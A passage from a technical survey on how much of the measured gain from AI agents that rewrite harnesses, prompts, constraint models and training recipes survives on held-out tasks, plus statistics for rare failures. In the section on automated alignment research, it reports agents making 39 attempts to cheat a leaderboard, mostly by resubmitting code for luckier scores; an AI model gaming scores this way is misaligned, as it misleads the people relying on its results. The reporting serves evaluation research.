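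The evidence about rankings comes from *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a competition on the same benchmark. People built the entries, so the results are only indirect evidence about solutions built by agents. In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt and code that an agent uses to plan its work. In the execution track, they changed the code that carries out a fixed plan. Every entry used the same language model. Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organizers then ran each team's best-scoring entry on 11 hidden scenarios.

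| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The ranking changed more in execution than in planning, even though average scores fell less. Planning scores fell by 11 points, but the teams stayed partly in the same order. In execution, where scores hardly fell, the held-out ranking bore no relation to the public one. The public leader dropped from 72.73 to 45.45, while two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

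Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public iteration and hidden evaluation reward different behaviours. Chance is at least as good an explanation for the execution track. One scenario is worth 9.1 points, so the leader lost three scenarios and the other two teams gained two each. A team that truly succeeds on 55% of scenarios has a standard deviation of 15 points on a set of 11. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and their errors were independent, the expected correlation between two such sets would be:

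10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31

That assumes no tailoring or shift. The 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so it includes 0.31. A large shift also seems unlikely. The analysis describes the hidden scenarios as covering unseen classes of equipment, but the ones it lists closely resemble the public ones and mostly concern the same chillers.

The planning track gives better evidence that a ranking can partly carry over, though its interval is also wide, from about 0.35 to 0.87. Its top entries were also hard to rank. Three entries at or just below the highest public score got 63.64, 54.55 and 45.45 on the hidden scenarios, a difference of two scenarios between the best and worst of them.

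*Beyond Static Leaderboards* counts a Spearman correlation below 0.85 on at least two of three tests as support for its claim that benchmark rankings don't transfer. The tests use randomly held-out scenarios, a different class of equipment, and reworded or cluttered versions of the same scenarios. But noise from small scenario sets can produce a low correlation by itself. With 11 scenarios in each set, independent errors and an average success rate of 55%, the entries' true success rates would need a standard deviation of about 29 points for the correlation to reach 0.85. The threshold is also lenient toward rankings that do change, since under the normal model about one pair of entries in six still changes order at a correlation of 0.85.

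A correlation describes a whole group of solutions, so it can't directly rank the members of that group. The position paper therefore proposes a separate score for each one:

score = α × average on the benchmark − β × variation in rank across the three tests − γ × spread of scores across scenarios

The researchers haven't fixed the weights α, β and γ or tested the score. A flaw in the score as written is that it would not penalize an agent for dropping from first on the benchmark to tenth on all three tests, because the agent's rank did not vary between the tests.

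The competition also provides a real example of how changing the mix can reverse a ranking. The final ranking weighted planning at 40% and execution at 60%. The winning team scored 56.53 for planning and 57.32 for execution, and the runner-up scored 60.05 and 54.59. With equal weights and the same track scores, the runner-up would have won by 0.4 points. The organizers tried 80 combinations of this weight and the scaling of another part of the score, and the official winner stayed first in only 44% of them.

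### Rankings of harnesses

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, test more directly how an agent's search affects the ranking of solutions. They ran five methods of improving a harness, all with the same starting point, number of candidates and underlying model (Claude Opus 4.8). The methods searched on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then ran the final harnesses on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work. The last column averages the results on those three benchmarks.

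| Method | 120 search tasks | 40 held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |

RRSI, the researchers' own method, had the lowest search score of the five and the highest average on the other benchmarks. The other four methods kept the same order in five of their six pairs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8 between the two rankings. The researchers describe the ranking as inverted, and the correlation across all five methods is −0.1, almost entirely because RRSI moved from last place to first.

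RRSI limits how many edits a candidate can combine, rejects edits that mention particular tasks, and requires a larger gain before it accepts a costlier harness. These rules should reduce tailoring to the search tasks, so RRSI should gain less on those tasks and lose less elsewhere. Xia and colleagues tested this by removing the rules for proposals, the rules for acceptance, or both. The four variants, including the full method, ranked in exactly the opposite order on the other benchmarks from their order on the search tasks. The harness scored 92.8 on the search tasks and 40.3 on the other benchmarks without either set of rules, and 90.5 and 43.6 with the full method.

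This pattern fits the condition for an inversion when some solutions are more tailored than others. With only four variants, however, an exact reversal of the ranking would happen by chance one time in 24, and two of the variants were only 0.2 points apart on the search tasks. On the held-out legal tasks, all four were within half a point of each other. RRSI's advantage therefore appeared when the kind of work changed, and the experiment gives little evidence of an inversion on new tasks of the same kind.

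### Rankings that carried over

In other comparisons, the order changed little. On *RehearsalBench*, the same five models led on both the benchmark and real changes, and the same three trailed. Claude Sonnet moved the most, from second on the benchmark to fifth on real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place had almost equal scores. The correlation was 0.92, but its 95% interval extends down to 0.50, so the agreement could be weaker than it looks.

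*SHELF* (2026) uses artificial texts to test embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. On one task, its ranking of the models had Spearman correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 with their rankings on two collections of real texts. Agreement was similar in a later comparison with 24 models. The rankings on the two real collections correlated with each other at 0.96.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested the stability of its model rankings by repeatedly drawing half of its 899 questions. In a preliminary run, the ranking of the top ten models had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the full-set ranking, and the leading model stayed first in 94% of the draws. Some of this agreement is automatic because each half is part of the full set. Even with all the questions, the benchmark can't distinguish between models that score less than about 2 points apart.

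Results like these support the argument in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that a benchmark such as ImageNet is more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will be wrong on other data. But most of these results come from comparing models that different organizations developed separately, whereas an agent's search produces many close variants of one solution, all revised against the same cases.

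*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) measured how hard it is to rank such variants by comparing the estimated scores of 60 harness candidates from one search with their scores on all 130 validation cases. The rank correlation was 0.13 when the estimates used about 9 cases and 0.62 when they used about 26. Even with about 26 cases, the candidate with the highest estimate ranked twelfth on all 130, scoring 51.3% against 54.7% for the best candidate. The candidate with the highest estimate from about 9 cases ranked tenth, so the less accurate ranking happened to pick a slightly better candidate in this search.

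## How much of the measured gain has survived on held-out tasks?

If the pump company already has a program in use, it mainly needs to know how much better the agent's final version will do on new logs, and it may not need to rank many programs. Researchers have measured this improvement for prompts, harnesses, training recipes and other things that agents build. In some experiments almost all of the gain disappeared on held-out tasks, while in others it was as large as during the search.

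### Two revisions on five puzzle games

In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment from Section 1, two revisions of a harness raised the average score by 8.42 points on five development games but by only 2.80 on twenty held-out games. Lehmann and Vahdati used seven models and also ran two of them at a higher level of reasoning effort, for a total of nine conditions. In each condition, the model built three harnesses independently. This produced 27 *lineages*, each with an initial harness and two revisions.

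The models wrote their harnesses with OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness that stayed the same throughout, and then played the games through the harnesses they had written. They started with documentation and a program for calling the model, but no code for solving games. A new version qualified if it ran properly on two development games, whatever its score. The model received the records of play, scores and costs, and it could rewrite anything or leave the harness as it was.

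The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35 points, so the revisions may have helped by a useful amount or not at all. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more. Held-out scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12, a split that chance could easily produce. Nine lineages improved by more than five points, and three got worse by more than five.

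Results varied widely even with the same model and settings. With GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, one lineage gained 33.2 points and the other two lost 15.2 and 10.7. In the successful lineage, the model found that its harness was hitting its own limit of 100 decisions. It raised the limit, improved the descriptions of objects on the screen and added a memory of completed levels. The held-out score rose from 29.2 to 53.6 after that revision, but the changes were made together, so it is impossible to tell which one helped.

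Another Sol lineage, at the higher effort setting, replaced one long conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the held-out score fell from 44.0 to 22.0.

The overstatement depends heavily on one development game. Leaving that game out reduces it from 5.62 points to 3.02. But three of the nine conditions scored close to zero throughout, which lowers the averages for both the held-out gain and the overstatement. Without those conditions, the gain is 4.82 points (−1.44 to 11.38) and the overstatement is 8.52.

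The held-out gain was small even though there was room for improvement. Tycho, a harness that people helped to develop, scored 100 on all of the held-out games with Claude Opus 5, while the final harnesses that Opus 5 built at the same effort setting averaged 39.95. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Tycho's developers had used all 25 public games to choose between designs.

### Running the same harness again

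Lehmann and Vahdati scored each version once, so part of any change could be variation between runs. To measure this variation, they took one finished harness from the lineage that had gained 33.2 points and ran it ten times on the twenty held-out games. Its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with an average of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 3.99 points. Its original score of 53.6 was the second highest of the ten, so the gain was smaller than first measured, but still very large.

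The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or about 5.6 points. If other harnesses vary as much, two equally good versions would appear to differ by more than five points over a third of the time, so some of the nine improvements and three losses could be noise. Averaging over 27 lineages reduces the standard error from this noise to about 1.1 points, compared with the total of about 2.2 implied by the interval for the average gain. Most of the uncertainty in that average would then come from real differences between lineages.

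Repeated runs of the initial and final harnesses in three lineages indicate that revising a harness can do substantial good or harm, even though the average effect is uncertain. One lineage gained 30.8 points (95% interval 10.0 to 51.7), another lost 16.6 (5.0 to 28.2), and the third showed no clear change.

### Keeping an earlier version

All 54 revisions changed the harness. The smallest changed 84 lines of code, and the median was 449. All the revised harnesses passed the check that they could run, including those that later scored worse.

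Lehmann and Vahdati then asked what would have happened if the models had kept whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games. They would have kept the initial harness in nine lineages, the first revision in six and the second in twelve. The average held-out gain would have risen from 2.80 to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), and the number of lineages ending below their starting score would have fallen from twelve to five. The average cost per game would have risen from $7.57 to $9.15.

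Development scores still overstate the gain under this rule. The rule picks the highest of three development scores, so the average development gain is at least the last revision's 8.42 points, and the overstatement is at least 3.9 points. The rule works better than always keeping the last revision because a bad revision often lowers the development score too. For example, in the Sol lineage that cut its costs, the development score fell from 37.1 to 31.7.

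The researchers devised the rule after seeing the held-out results, so its 4.53-point gain is weaker evidence than a result from a rule fixed in advance. Its advantage over always keeping the last revision was 1.72 points (0.38 to 3.67), and it was less stable when they left out individual development games. Picking the best version by its held-out score would have given a gain of 6.13 points, but choosing and scoring versions on the same data inflates that figure (the winner's curse).

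### Other searches for better harnesses

The average gain of zero on 34 held-out command-line tasks, described in Section 1, comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. The paper also reports that, on comparable budgets, searching for a better harness did no better than *test-time scaling*, which uses the extra computation to solve each task. Even a real rise in the search score may therefore be no larger than the gain from giving the original harness more attempts.

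The same researchers found harness search useful when they let it specialize. Harnesses that adapted to individual tasks beat a search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench games. A harness intended for one game doesn't have to work on others, so fitting it closely to that game can be the right strategy.

Ursekar and colleagues found more consistent held-out gains in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. They tested five models as optimizers on four tasks, running each model through two coding harnesses. An optimizer could use at most four full passes through the development cases and four through the validation cases before it nominated a version. The table gives the held-out gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain, based on the average of each configuration's runs. The last column counts the configurations whose gain exceeded the researchers' estimate of measurement noise for that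 task.

| Task | Average held-out gain | Lowest to highest | Above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.43 | 0.07 to 0.63 | 10 of 10 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.48 | 7 of 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 8 of 10 |
| GAIA | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 | 10 of 10 |

The starting harnesses, which the researchers deliberately left untuned, partly explain these results. The GAIA harness didn't work at all, so the gains on GAIA reflect building a working agent from almost nothing. Results also varied with the optimizer. On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Opus 5 achieved 0.41 and 0.48 through its two coding harnesses, while GPT-5.6 Terra achieved −0.03 and 0.02.

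Lehmann and Vahdati cite a much worse outcome from SEAGym, a test environment for agents that revise themselves. One schedule would have looked successful if judged by its completed updates (39 of 40 planned), but its success rate on the test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points.

### Searching again when new tasks arrive

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tests what happens when an optimizer gets new tasks after its first search. Three optimizers each improved a copy of the same GPT-5.5 agent on a group of hard command-line tasks. The researchers scored the resulting agents on those tasks and a new group, then let each optimizer search again on the combined set. Each agent attempted every task twice. The reported percentages are consistent with 12 tasks in the first group and 22 in total.

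| Agent | First tasks, after first search | All tasks, after first search | All tasks, after second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's agent gained 8.3 points on the first tasks but scored below the starting agent on the combined set, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. However, the combined set has only 22 tasks, and GEPA's agent succeeded in just one fewer attempt than the starting agent, 24 of 44 against 25. The combined scores also understate any loss on the new tasks because they include the tasks GEPA had searched on. Assuming the results on the first tasks carried over to the combined set, GEPA's agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts at the new tasks, compared with 10 for the starting agent, 13 for RELAI-VCL and 14 for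 Meta-Harness. With only ten new tasks, these differences could also be due to chance.

GEPA's prompt provides better evidence of tailoring. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first search, and the new text consisted of lessons named after particular tasks. Meta-Harness instead made its agent better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling badly formed tool calls. Those repairs could help on any task, which is consistent with Meta-Harness's better results on the new tasks.

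RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. Its agent beat the starting agent by 16.7 points on the first tasks and by 15.9 points on the combined set. RELAI's own researchers ran the comparison. They didn't test RELAI-VCL without this rule, so the result doesn't show that the rule caused the difference.

### Two examples and a written requirement

The largest drop came when agents built other agents from written instructions. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 assignments. Ten of these, the Creation tasks, asked for a complete new agent for a job such as translating scientific PDFs or proving theorems. The coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases it could use to test its work and get a score. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six hidden cases and had a language model grade the results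 from 0 to 100 against criteria drawn from the requirement.

Creation runs that ended development with a score of at least 90 delivered agents that averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The coding agent started from an empty workspace, so there was no earlier version to improve on, and the development scores overstated performance by the full difference, an average of at least 80 points.

That average mixes crashes with poor answers. An agent scores zero on any case where it fails to launch, runs out of time or produces no readable output. A score of 9.9 could mean that nine out of ten attempts crashed and the rest were nearly perfect, or that every attempt worked and met about a tenth of the criteria. Wang and colleagues describe both kinds of failure, with some agents overfitting to the examples and others having code that looked complete but did nothing useful when it ran.

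An agent that scored 90 on the examples must have been able to run when it was scored. If it crashes on a hidden case because it can't handle a new kind of input, that is a failure to generalize. But an agent can also time out by chance, or break because the coding agent edited it after its last scored trial, since in Creation tasks the researchers test whatever is in the workspace at the end.

The hidden cases are also designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so a coding agent that builds only what the examples need will fail them. The 9.9 therefore measures how well the finished agents met the full requirement, and only part of the shortfall is overfitting in the sense of Section 1.

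The five Optimization tasks match that definition more closely. In each task, the coding agent tries to improve a working agent, and the development and hidden cases come from the same pool. The tasks average 22 development cases and 49 hidden cases. Only 13 of the 25 runs scored higher than the starting agent on the hidden cases. None of the five coding agents closed more than an average of 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

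Wang and colleagues also tried giving the coding agents more examples, a prescribed design, an instruction to test their work, or more time per case. Scores changed, but they stayed low on the hidden cases.

### Reformulating optimization problems

Agents have done much better with only three training cases. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) asked an agent to improve constraint models, which describe a problem, such as scheduling jobs or planning a route, as a set of variables, rules and a quantity to optimize. A separate program, the solver, looks for the best solution. Two models of the same problem can allow the same solutions but take the solver very different amounts of time.

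The agent received a model and three training instances, such as three sets of jobs to schedule. It wrote new versions of the model until it had five that worked, then picked the one it considered best. The researchers compared this version with the original on ten test instances to see which led the solver to a better solution within 60 seconds. They repeated this for fifteen problems and ran the agent ten times on each.

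The new model was better than the original in 363 of 450 training comparisons (80.7%) and 1,028 of 1,500 test comparisons (68.5%). The training comparisons therefore overstated the gain by 12.1 percentage points. Differences between solver runs had little effect on the total. About 3% of the verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the measurements of the original models.

Success on the three training instances also predicted success on the ten test instances. Runs that improved all three training instances improved 8.6 test instances on average, while those that improved two, one or none improved 4.9, 2.8 and 0.3 respectively. Voboril and Szeider suggest that users can discard weak runs on this basis. But part of the relationship comes from differences between problems. For Quadratic Assignment, the agent's models did better in all 30 training comparisons and 99 of 100 test comparisons,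 while for a knapsack problem they did better in none. The pooled figures therefore don't show how well three instances separate good and bad runs on the same problem.

An automatic check helped to keep out faulty models by testing each new solution against the original model's constraints. In one run, the agent deleted a constraint because every optimal solution would satisfy it anyway. But the solver often stops before it finds an optimal solution, and the check rejected the model on two of the three training instances. The agent's final model in that run beat the original on all ten test instances. In the 1,500 test comparisons, no new model returned a solution that broke the original constraints.

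Most of the gain came from generating several models and choosing among them. A single attempt improved only 64 of 150 test instances. Taking the best of five independently written models, without letting the agent learn from its failures, improved 101, and the full agent improved 102.8 on average. With twenty independent models, choosing by results on the training instances improved 106 test instances, while choosing by the test results would have improved 128. The winner's curse inflates that last figure, but the gap suggests that choosing on three training instances often misses the best model.

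### Longer searches with stricter rules

*RRSI*, the method from Section 5 that limits edits and requires stronger evidence for costly ones, also produced gains that carried over to held-out tasks. Its searches ran for 20 to 40 rounds, compared with two revisions in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment. The scores in Section 5 show these gains over the starting harness for all five methods that Xia and colleagues compared.

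| Method | 120 search tasks | 40 held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| HarnessX | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | 1.7 | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

On average, the gain on new legal tasks was as large as the gain during the search. Four of the five methods had none of RRSI's rules, so those rules can't explain why the gains carried over to new tasks of the same kind. The larger set of search tasks may be part of the reason. On other kinds of work, most of the average gain disappeared, and only RRSI gained more than a point.

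Xia and colleagues report that RRSI's harnesses generally improved on held-out tasks and other benchmarks in coding, office-style work and engineering design. These harnesses also cost less to run than those from searches without RRSI's rules. The experiments didn't cover searches that also train the underlying model or agents with very different designs.

### One benchmark or several

The variety of cases used in a search can matter as much as the number of cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to design training recipes that correct faults such as dishonesty in small language models. According to the commentary *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard. Each recipe trained a fresh copy of the small model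 for about half an hour on one GPU.

The agents normally tried to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten faults, the top recipe on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. If the recipes had no effect and each was equally likely to win or lose, all ten would win about once in a thousand times. This is good evidence that the recipes worked, but it doesn't show how much of the measured gain survived.

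In a separate experiment, the agents used only one benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which outside text tricks a model into following hidden instructions. The best recipe closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. The researchers concluded that the recipe had adapted to surface features of the first benchmark rather than memorized its questions.

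In later tests, some recipes also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose those recipes, so by then it was no longer held out. The only test they had not used in choosing was a further series of automated conversations in which another model probed for the fault, and the recipes helped in almost every case there.

A recipe can also raise scores on its target task while lowering them on others. The researchers rejected recipes that clearly reduced scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. But some recipes passed despite drops of 9.5 to 12 percentage points in instruction-following, because the measurements were too uncertain to rule out chance.

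Some agents tried to exploit that kind of uncertainty. The researchers confirmed 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 proposals. Most often, the agents resubmitted the same code in the hope of a luckier score. One cheating recipe reached the top three of the leaderboard, but none was among the methods the researchers reported.

### Remembering a task and learning to solve new ones

A solution can work on new examples of familiar tasks without helping on unfamiliar ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests AI systems on a stream of 200 grid puzzles from 25 tasks. Each task has its own hidden rule and returns later with new inputs. A system receives one penalty point for each wrong answer and each worked example it requests, and sixteen if it fails to solve the puzzle. The score is the fraction by which the system's penalty falls compared with a run in which the researchers erase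 its memory before every puzzle.

After the stream, the researchers stopped all learning and tested each system on new puzzles from the same 25 tasks and on 100 unseen tasks. A harness running GLM-5.3 Flash, with instructions to store a program for each task, saved 74% on the familiar tasks but only 7% on the unseen ones (95% interval −2% to 16%). A stored program captures the rule of one task, so it is useful only when that task returns.

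Training a model's weights helped more with new tasks than improving the harness did. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to imitate GLM's moves and saved 57% on familiar tasks and 29% on new ones (23% to 35%). Because the comparison involves two different models, and the smaller one learned from a more capable teacher, it doesn't show that training weights is generally better than improving a harness. Lenton and colleagues show that a large gain on familiar tasks is weak evidence about performance on new ones.

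### Comparing the results

The table lists the main results, with a dash for any missing figure. Units differ between rows, so the two gains can be compared only within a row.

| Study | What the agent built | Cases in the search | Gain in the search | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and Vahdati, last revision | Game harness | 5 games | 8.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Lehmann and Vahdati, best development score | Game harness | 5 games | At least 8.4 points | 4.5 points |
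| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* | Command-line harness | 45 training, 10 validation tasks | — | 0.0 points |
| Ursekar and colleagues | Harnesses for four tasks | — | — | 13 to 43% of the possible gain |
| *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, GEPA | Prompt | About 12 tasks | 8.3 points | −2.3 points, old and new tasks |
| *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, RELAI-VCL | Harness | About 12 tasks | 16.7 points | 15.9 points, old and new tasks |
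| Wang and colleagues, runs that reached 90 | Complete agent | 2 cases | At least 90 points | 9.9 points |
| Voboril and Szeider | Constraint model | 3 instances | Better in 80.7% of comparisons | Better in 68.5% |
| Xia and colleagues, RRSI | Harness for legal work | 120 tasks | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, single benchmark | Training recipe | 1 benchmark | 70.9% of the gap | 2.0% and −11.9% |
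| Lenton and colleagues, guided harness | Stored programs | 25 tasks | 74% saved, same tasks | 7% saved |
| Lenton and colleagues, trained model | Model weights | 25 tasks | 57% saved, same tasks | 29% saved |

Few of these studies varied one design feature while keeping the rest fixed, so any explanation of why their results differ is tentative. The number of cases explains little by itself, since three instances were enough for many constraint models while five games gave an uncertain gain for harnesses. Similarity between the search and held-out cases probably matters more. Instances of a scheduling problem all share the same structure, so a better description of the problem tends to help with all of them. By contrast, each ARC-AGI-3 game has its own rules, and the hidden cases in *AgentSWE* test requirements that the examples leave out.

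How much of the gain survives also depends on the starting version. Ursekar and colleagues began with simple, untuned harnesses, and Voboril and Szeider left a standard technique for speeding up the solver out of their original models, so in both cases the agent had general improvements to find. In Hu and Tang's results (Section 2), much of the real gain likewise came from the first rewrite of a crude instruction, and later rewrites mostly did harm.

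Some procedures can reject a bad change, while others keep whatever the agent wrote last. RRSI and RELAI-VCL both have rules for rejecting changes, and the constraint-model agent chose among five working versions. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, the models always adopted the new version, and choosing by development score would have recovered some of the loss. The strongest evidence for such rules is Xia and colleagues' own test in Section 5, where removing the rules raised the search score but lowered the scores on other kinds of work.

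## What if the failures that matter are rare?

The gains in Section 6 are averages over at most a few hundred tasks. A solution can raise such an average and still fail disastrously once in a thousand cases, because a set of that size often contains no such case. In the pump example, the program might report that a pump about to burst is sound. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem with language models, which have so many users that behaviour nobody saw in development is likely to appear after release.

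### What a clean record proves

Suppose the final program misses no bursting pump in the 2,000 locked logs. If it misses one in a fraction p of all logs, its chance of getting through n independent logs without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation is called the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is 1.5% for 200 logs and 0.15% for 2,000. If the company checks 100,000 logs a year, missing no bursts in 2,000 logs is still compatible with missing about 150 a year.

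This calculation assumes that the logs are a random sample of those the program will process, and that someone would notice a failure. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tries to satisfy the first assumption by testing new models on conversations from real use. The paper argues that the remaining requirements are to simulate enough conversations and to use a sensitive enough method to find misbehaviour in them.

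The company must also have chosen the program before looking at these results. If it used the 2,000 logs to choose among K versions, it should replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05 / K. For twenty versions, the limit doubles to 0.30%. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) makes this correction, which applies the union bound from Section 3, so that its limits on failure rates hold for all candidates at once.

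### Repeated attempts and new kinds of failure

A low rate per attempt can be misleading when a system gets many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four steps, the testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. The testers want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. Their results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at single steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the testers' prepared starting points, an assumption the testers can't check with this test.

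A company that finds a failure will usually fix it and continue testing, so it also needs to know how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability as the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases tested. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on this probability. The company can check the limit after every case and stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough.

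Their method works like a series of bets against new failures. Let x be 1 if a case reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, let u be the rate the company wants to rule out, and let λ be a stake between 0 and 1. The wealth starts at 1 and grows or shrinks with each case:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(u − x))

If the chance of a new failure is u or higher, these bets don't make money on average, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance is below u. With a stake of 1 and no new failures, reaching 20 takes about 3 / u cases, the same as under the rule of three. A single new failure would nearly wipe out that wealth, so Li and colleagues average over many stakes and starting times.

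On records of real coding-agent sessions, their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit that is valid for only one look at the data. In their setting, the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testing continues. But an optimizing agent that rewrites the program can raise that chance, so the company would have to restart the calculation after a rewrite.

### How a search favours unseen failures

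Suppose the agent writes twenty versions that each fail on one log in 200. The chance that a version gets through 200 training logs without a failure is (199/200)^200, or 37%, so about seven of the twenty should show no failures. If the versions are otherwise equal, the search will keep one of those seven, although it is no safer than the other thirteen.

A clean record is more useful when the versions differ in safety. If ten versions fail on 0.1% of logs and another ten fail on 1%, about eight of the safer ten and one of the others will have clean records. If the company picks a clean version at random, it then has an 86% chance of getting one of the safer ten.

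The search does more damage when a change brings a small, common benefit and a rare, serious failure. Suppose the program checks for frozen sensors because they can hide a bursting pump, which happens in one log in 400. The check also causes false alarms, so removing it raises accuracy on the other logs by one percentage point. There is a 61% chance that none of the 200 training logs contains a hidden burst. In that case, removing the check looks like a pure improvement in every round, because the agent reuses the same logs.

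Even if one log contains a hidden burst, missing it loses only half a point, so the removal still raises the score. Accuracy penalizes a missed pump burst no more than a false alarm. The two wrong graphics programs in Section 4 also contained errors that could not affect the search score, because they were in code that no measured setting ran.

### A rare loss can reverse the ranking

Now measure the programs in money. Program A, without the check, earns $1 on an ordinary log but loses $600 on the one log in 400 where a frozen sensor hides a burst. Program B keeps the check and earns $0.50 on every log. Their true averages are:

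A: (399 × $1 − $600) / 400 = −$0.50

B: $0.50

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| True average | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| True median | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Average on 200 logs with no hidden burst (61% of sets) | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Average on 200 logs with one hidden burst (30% of sets) | −$2.01 | $0.50 |

A is worse by a dollar per log on average, yet it leads on 61% of 200-log sets. This rank inversion is due entirely to chance, so it becomes less likely with more data. On 2,000 logs, A leads only if the set contains at most one hidden burst, which happens about 4% of the time.

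The median would favour A however many logs the company collected, because it ignores the size of losses that affect only one log in 400. A count of wins would also favour A, which does better than B on 399 logs out of 400. The average reflects the loss only if a hidden burst appears in the sample. When none does, A earns exactly $1 on every log, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and the comparison looks certain, even though the company has no information about the loss that matters most.

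The company can calculate how rare the loss must be for A to be worthwhile from an estimate of a burst's cost, without estimating how often bursts occur. If A loses $600 on a fraction p of logs, its average is 1 − 601p dollars. This is more than B's average only if p is below 0.083%, or about one log in 1,200. By the formula for clean records, the company would need about 3,600 logs, none with a hidden burst, to support the claim that p is this low at 95% confidence.

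### How many cases does it take to compare rare rates?

Suppose two programs fail on 1% and 0.5% of logs, and the company tests each on its own random set of n logs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For these rates, n is about 4,700 logs per program. With 2,000 each, the company would expect 20 failures from one program and 10 from the other, but it would detect the difference less than half the time. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need about 47,000 logs per program. (Section 8 covers how scoring both programs on the same cases changes such calculations.)

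Measuring a single failure rate precisely also takes many cases. The relative standard error is about 1 / √(number of failures), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that means about 100,000 random cases. The company can get more information from fewer cases, but each method adds an assumption.

### Oversampling the hard cases

If the company suspects that some logs are harder than others, it can test more of those and then correct for their true share:

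estimated rate = sum over groups of (group's share of real cases × failure rate measured in that group)

Suppose 5% of logs have missing readings, and the program fails on 4% of these and on no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%. A random sample of 2,000 logs would contain about four failures, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. If the company instead tests 1,000 logs with missing readings and 1,000 without, it should see about 40 failures, and the standard error falls to 0.03 points.

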